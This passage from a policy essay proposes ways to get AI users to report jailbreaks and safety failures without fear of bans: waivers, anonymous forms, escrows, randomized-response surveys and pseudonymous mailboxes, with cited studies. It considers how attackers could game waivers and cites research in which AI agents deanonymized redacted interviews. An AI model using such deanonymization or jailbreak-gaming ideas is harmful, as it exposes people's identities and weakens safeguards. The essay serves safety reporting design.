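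The $20 personal benefit from the earlier example, minus the $5 of effort, brings the programmer's net gain to $105. So they would report unless they thought the report itself had more than about a 0.5 percent chance of getting them banned. That is seven times the risk they would accept without the waiver.

Insurance against punishment is most useful to people who think they may have been caught. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can often assume that a controller saw it on radar. A hobbyist whose jailbreak worked has good reason to think that nobody noticed, so the insurance is worth little to them, and their willingness to report depends mostly on the promise not to use the report as evidence. Danish law penalizes officials who break that promise, but an AI company can change its terms whenever it likes.

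To be credible, the promise would have to be part of the user's contract and keep covering any report sent while it was in force. It also needs a useful remedy, because the liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms would make a lawsuit hardly worth bringing. The whistleblower bill suggests a better remedy, reinstatement. The independent body could have the power to order reinstatement when a company bans someone who holds a valid receipt.

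### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

Each pilot has one license, in their own name, which takes a lot of time and money to earn. The FAA can therefore check whether a pilot has broken a rule in the past five years. Someone could abuse an AI company's waiver by opening a new account every week and claiming a first offense each time. The company could limit the waiver to accounts that are at least three months old or have a verified owner, but this would leave out a new user who discovers something dangerous on their first day. The independent body could make an exception for a new account if it decided the report was valuable enough.

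Waiving bans for people who report is of little use to an attacker with throwaway accounts, who loses almost nothing when one is banned. The greater risk is someone who has a single account they value and is tempted to ask for something harmful. If they value the account at $20,000 and have a 10 percent chance of losing it, the ban deters them with an expected loss of $2,000. A waiver that works nine times out of ten would cut that to $200. The limits on topics, on repeat use and on continuing after the first failure are meant mainly for this person.

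Pilots who ignore the rules also risk their own lives, and Danish investigators found gross negligence and substance abuse to be extremely rare. When somebody misuses an AI model, the victims are usually other people. No AI company has published how many of the people who report jailbreaks turn out to be attackers, so a company would do well to start with low-risk subjects and see who applies.

An attacker who reports a jailbreak risks losing the use of it, because the company may then fix it. The limit of one waiver a year also makes it less attractive to report a weak jailbreak and keep a better one, and the waiver would cover only the jailbreak described on the receipt.

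Finally, pilots are trained to recognize an error and describe it precisely, whereas AI users often don't know whether an answer counts as a safety failure. If a service had 500 million users and one in 10,000 reported something each month, the independent body would receive 50,000 reports a month, about five times as many as NASA does. Many would be mistaken, and some would come from chatbots. The body could sort them automatically and have people read those that describe a new kind of failure, but it should issue a receipt for every report sent in good faith. A user who has admitted to breaking a rule needs that protection even if the company already knew about the flaw.

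## Channels that hide who reported

A company can break a promise not to punish people for their reports, but it can't punish someone it can't identify. Reporting channels can hide the sender in four main ways, each of which leaves the company with less information.

| Channel | What the company sees | What it can't do to the reporter | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous form | The report, without a name or account | Trace the report through the form | The chance to ask questions, and the sender's track record |
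| Independent intermediary | An edited report | Get the name from the intermediary once it has deleted it | The exact prompt, and some time |
| Escrow | Nothing until enough reports match | Single out the first person to complain | Every report that never finds a match |
| Random noise in a survey | A yes or no for each user, with some automatic yeses | Treat a yes as an admission | Everything except how common the failure is |

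### Anonymous forms and intermediaries

Only three of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey accepted anonymous reports. Many companies offer weaker protection. OpenAI promises on its web form that reports are "confidential to the reporter and OpenAI", which hides the sender from other people but not from OpenAI. Google requires users to sign in to send feedback and attaches the conversation, according to its *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Mistral AI states in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that filing a report gives the company the right to access the user's input as well as the answer.

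These arrangements may be enough for someone reporting a stranger's content, but they don't help the hobbyist reporting a jailbreak, who is afraid of the company itself.

A truly anonymous form would help, but if the hobbyist forgot to mention which model they used, nobody could ask them. The company also couldn't give extra weight to a report from someone whose last ten were accurate.

An independent intermediary can ask those questions before it removes the name, as NASA does for pilots. But the hobbyist has to trust the intermediary, which knows who they are until it deletes the name. A court order or a break-in during that time could expose them.

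### Complaints that wait for a match

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a channel for people who are willing to complain but don't want to be the first. Its main example is a student whom a professor has sexually harassed. The student gives a complaint to a trusted third party, the escrow agent, which keeps it secret until it has received a set number of complaints about the same professor, then forwards them all together.

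A lone accuser is easier to disbelieve and to retaliate against. With an escrow, a student who files a complaint knows that the university won't see it unless someone else has filed one too. The complaints are also more credible, because a student who doesn't know about an earlier complaint can't copy its details. Two students could still agree on a false story beforehand.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect of an escrow with values based on informal guesses from professors and students. In their main example, 10 percent of victims would complain directly without an escrow. Adding one raised the chance that a university would investigate a harasser from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. Nearly three quarters of the deposited complaints were never matched, and that share rose to 97 percent when the escrow required three complaints instead of two.

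An escrow can also make an investigation less likely. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70 percent of victims would complain directly, adding the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some people who would have gone straight to the university deposited their complaints instead. Ayres and Unkovic therefore recommend letting people complain directly even after making a deposit.

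The nonprofit Callisto has run escrows for survivors of sexual assault. Its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes a campus system that let survivors send a report directly to their school. Survivors not yet ready to report formally could place a report in escrow, and the system sent both reports to the school only when another student named the same person. In the current system, survivors enter the state where the assault happened, an identifier for the perpetrator (such as a social media handle), and their own contact details. Callisto says only the survivor can read an entry before there is a match.

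*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't. The site may not have caused all of that difference, since people who visited it were probably closer to reporting already.

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow in which several independent organizations each hold an encrypted piece of every complaint, so no single organization has to be trusted. A minority of them can't read a complaint or identify its sender. Each person chooses how many matching complaints, including their own, must be released together. If three people choose thresholds of two, three and five, the escrow releases nothing. If a fourth person chooses three, it releases every complaint except the one with a threshold of five.

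Escrow is a poor fit for jailbreaks. An engineer can test a jailbreak in minutes, so a second report adds little credibility, and the flaw stays open while the first report waits for a match. Two users might also describe the same technique so differently that the escrow wouldn't match their reports.

Depositing complaints with an outside body would work better when they concern the company's own behavior. One user who lost an account a week after sending a safety report can't show that the report was the reason. If 20 users deposited similar stories, with the dates of their reports and bans, a regulator would have something to investigate. The pattern might still be a coincidence at a company that bans millions of accounts, so the regulator would need to compare the ban rate among users who had sent safety reports with the rate among similar users who hadn't.

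### Hiding answers in random noise

A survey can protect people by deliberately recording some answers wrongly. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Warner and reports surprisingly few applications since. In one version, the respondent secretly rolls a die, says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. The interviewer can't tell whether a yes was the person's own answer or was required by the die.

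Software can add the noise instead. Suppose an AI company's survey asks, "Did a safeguard fail to stop a harmful answer?" For each user, the software has a 20 percent chance of recording a yes whatever they reply, and otherwise it records their reply. If p is the share of users who really answer yes, the share recorded as yes is

R = 0.2 + 0.8 × p

If the company finds that R is 28 percent, it can solve for p:

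p = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10

Ten percent of users said that a safeguard had failed. Out of every 100 users, 28 have a yes on record, but 18 of those 28 said no. A recorded yes doesn't prove that the user said yes, but it raises the chance from 10 percent to about 36 percent. A company willing to punish people on suspicion could still misuse the answers.

The noise also makes the estimate less precise. With n users, its variance is R(1 − R) / (0.8² × n), compared with p(1 − p) / n if everyone answered a direct question honestly. In this example, that is 0.315/n against 0.09/n, so the company needs 3.5 times as many users for the same precision. To estimate the share to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 3,000 users instead of 860. The gap is much larger for rarer failures, and if only 1 percent of users had seen one, the company would need 26 times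 as many users.

The company can avoid needing most of these extra users by assigning exactly two automatic yeses in every group of ten users. It then needs only 1.25 times as many users as a direct survey, or about 1,100 in the first example. But this protects users less well, because if three users in a group have a yes on record, at least one of them must have answered yes themselves.

More noise gives users more protection but requires a larger survey. If the software recorded an automatic yes half the time, a recorded yes would have only an 18 percent chance of being real, but the survey would need 11 times as many users as a direct question. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) finds the same tradeoff in established designs, where aiming for high statistical power can increase the risk to privacy.

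### The garment-factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this method at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They used software to add the noise because people who control the die often ignore rolls that require the sensitive answer, and if everyone did that, a yes would be incriminating again.

Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether, in the past year, their direct supervisor had threatened them or had physically or sexually harassed them. The researchers randomly assigned about half to answer direct questions. For the rest, the system automatically recorded a yes for two workers in every ten, and the interviewers explained this before asking the questions.

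The direct rates in the table come from the standard version of the survey. The last column is calculated from the increases, on the assumption that everyone answered truthfully once the noise protected them.

| Supervisor's behavior | Yes to a direct question | Increase with noise | Relative increase | Share of cases the direct question missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 31% |
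| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 74% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 73% |

Direct questions therefore missed about three in ten cases of threats and nearly three quarters of the physical and sexual harassment. They could have missed more, since some victims may have said no even with the noise.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the increases. About 9 percent of the workers in the noise group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but the increases remained substantial when the researchers counted all those workers' answers as no. The two groups also gave similar answers when interviewers asked them directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, which suggests that the noise hadn't simply made people more trusting in general.

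However, the interviewers also told the noise group that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance may have contributed to the result. They suggest repeating the experiment with the same wording but only one automatic yes in every hundred answers.

They also tried leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, but this did not significantly increase reporting. The workers might have assumed that the interviewers, who had phoned them, could identify them anyway. Similarly, AI users may not be reassured when a company removes their ID from a chat it can still find.

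The size of the increases won't carry over to AI users, who risk losing an account rather than their safety at work. But the two most sensitive subjects had by far the largest relative increases, so a direct survey might work well for patients whose questions about blood tests were wrongly blocked and still miss most people who had jailbroken a model.

The results also show a weakness of escrow. The researchers estimated that only 8 percent of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had two or more, so a complaint that needed a match within the team would usually never be released. The estimate probably exaggerates the problem, because it was based on about seven workers per team, while the average team had 53.

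### How a company could still recognize the reporter

A company can identify a user who reports a failure through an anonymous form by searching its chat logs for the exact prompt in the report. Leaving out the prompt would prevent this, but an engineer might then be unable to reproduce the failure. In *Just trying to help report errors*, OpenAI's staff told a customer to include the request ID, prompt and model when reporting a wrongly blocked image request. Those details are useful because they identify the exact request, which can also reveal the account that made it.

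An intermediary can write a new prompt that exploits the same weakness, as in the aviation-style rule proposed earlier. This works for general techniques, but not for failures that depend on the exact wording or on a long conversation that nobody else could plausibly have had.

Removing names from a conversation isn't enough to make it anonymous, either. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an AI agent to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They checked the matches by hand but couldn't fully verify them. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used artificial interviews based on real people, so they knew who each person was. They masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews where AI models had already identified the person. At least one model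 still identified the person in 85 percent of them.

The people in both studies had public information online, and a hobbyist who has published nothing would be harder to find. Still, an intermediary that forwards or publishes a whole chat should remove everything about the person's life and work that doesn't affect the failure.

Anonymous forms also attract spam. Someone can send thousands of invented jailbreaks, perhaps written by a chatbot, and the company has no account to suspend. Engineers can test each one, but this delays their work on genuine reports.

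Arun and colleagues' escrow limits abuse by capping how many anonymous complaints each person can send. People prove their identity once and receive a fixed number of single-use digital keys. A key shows that a registered person sent the complaint without revealing which one. An outside body could similarly give every AI customer five keys a year. Customers should get their keys when they open their accounts, because someone who requests one an hour after discovering a jailbreak is easy to identify.

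### Partial solutions for AI companies

The simplest improvement is a general report form that doesn't require an account. OpenAI already lets people report shared conversations without signing in, and it could accept descriptions of jailbreaks the same way. This would work best for someone who had seen a jailbreak on a forum and never tried it, because the company would have no record in its logs linking them to it.

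When a report does come from an account, the company can store the feedback separately from that account. Anthropic unlinks thumbs-down feedback from the user's ID, and it also removes the customer's ID when the feedback comes from a business product. Google keeps staff-reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These measures make a report harder to trace, but the original chat may still be in the user's history.

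A stronger separation would follow four rules:

1. Enforcement staff can't open the feedback database.
2. Engineers who work on a report can't search users' chats for its text.
3. The system records every search, and an outside auditor checks the records.
4. The form lists any exceptions, such as a credible plan to hurt someone, before the user sends anything.

Separate storage can't stop a filter from flagging the original chat on its own, so the hobbyist would also need the waiver proposed earlier.

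A pseudonymous mailbox would let the company ask questions without learning who the reporter is. When the hobbyist submits the form, it displays a long random code. An engineer leaves a question, such as "Does this still work in a new chat?", and the hobbyist uses the code to read it and reply. The company can also announce a fix there. An outside organization should run the mailbox, because the company might otherwise recognize the hobbyist's internet address from their normal use of the service.

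Finally, noisy surveys can show how many failures the company never hears about. Suppose 10 percent of users say they have seen a safeguard fail, but only 0.1 percent have ever reported one. Then at most about one in 100 of the people who noticed a failure told the company. The survey wouldn't reveal which safeguard had failed. It would also miss people who wanted the harmful answer and lied about it, and people who didn't realize an answer was dangerous.

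The company could use the same method to ask users, "Have you ever decided not to report a safety failure because you were worried about your account?" If about 2 percent would truthfully answer yes, the company would need roughly 41,000 responses to estimate that share to within half a percentage point, or about 3,800 if it fixed the number of automatic yeses in advance. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily survey that many, but an outside organization should collect the answers, because users who fear the company may not believe that its software really adds the noise.
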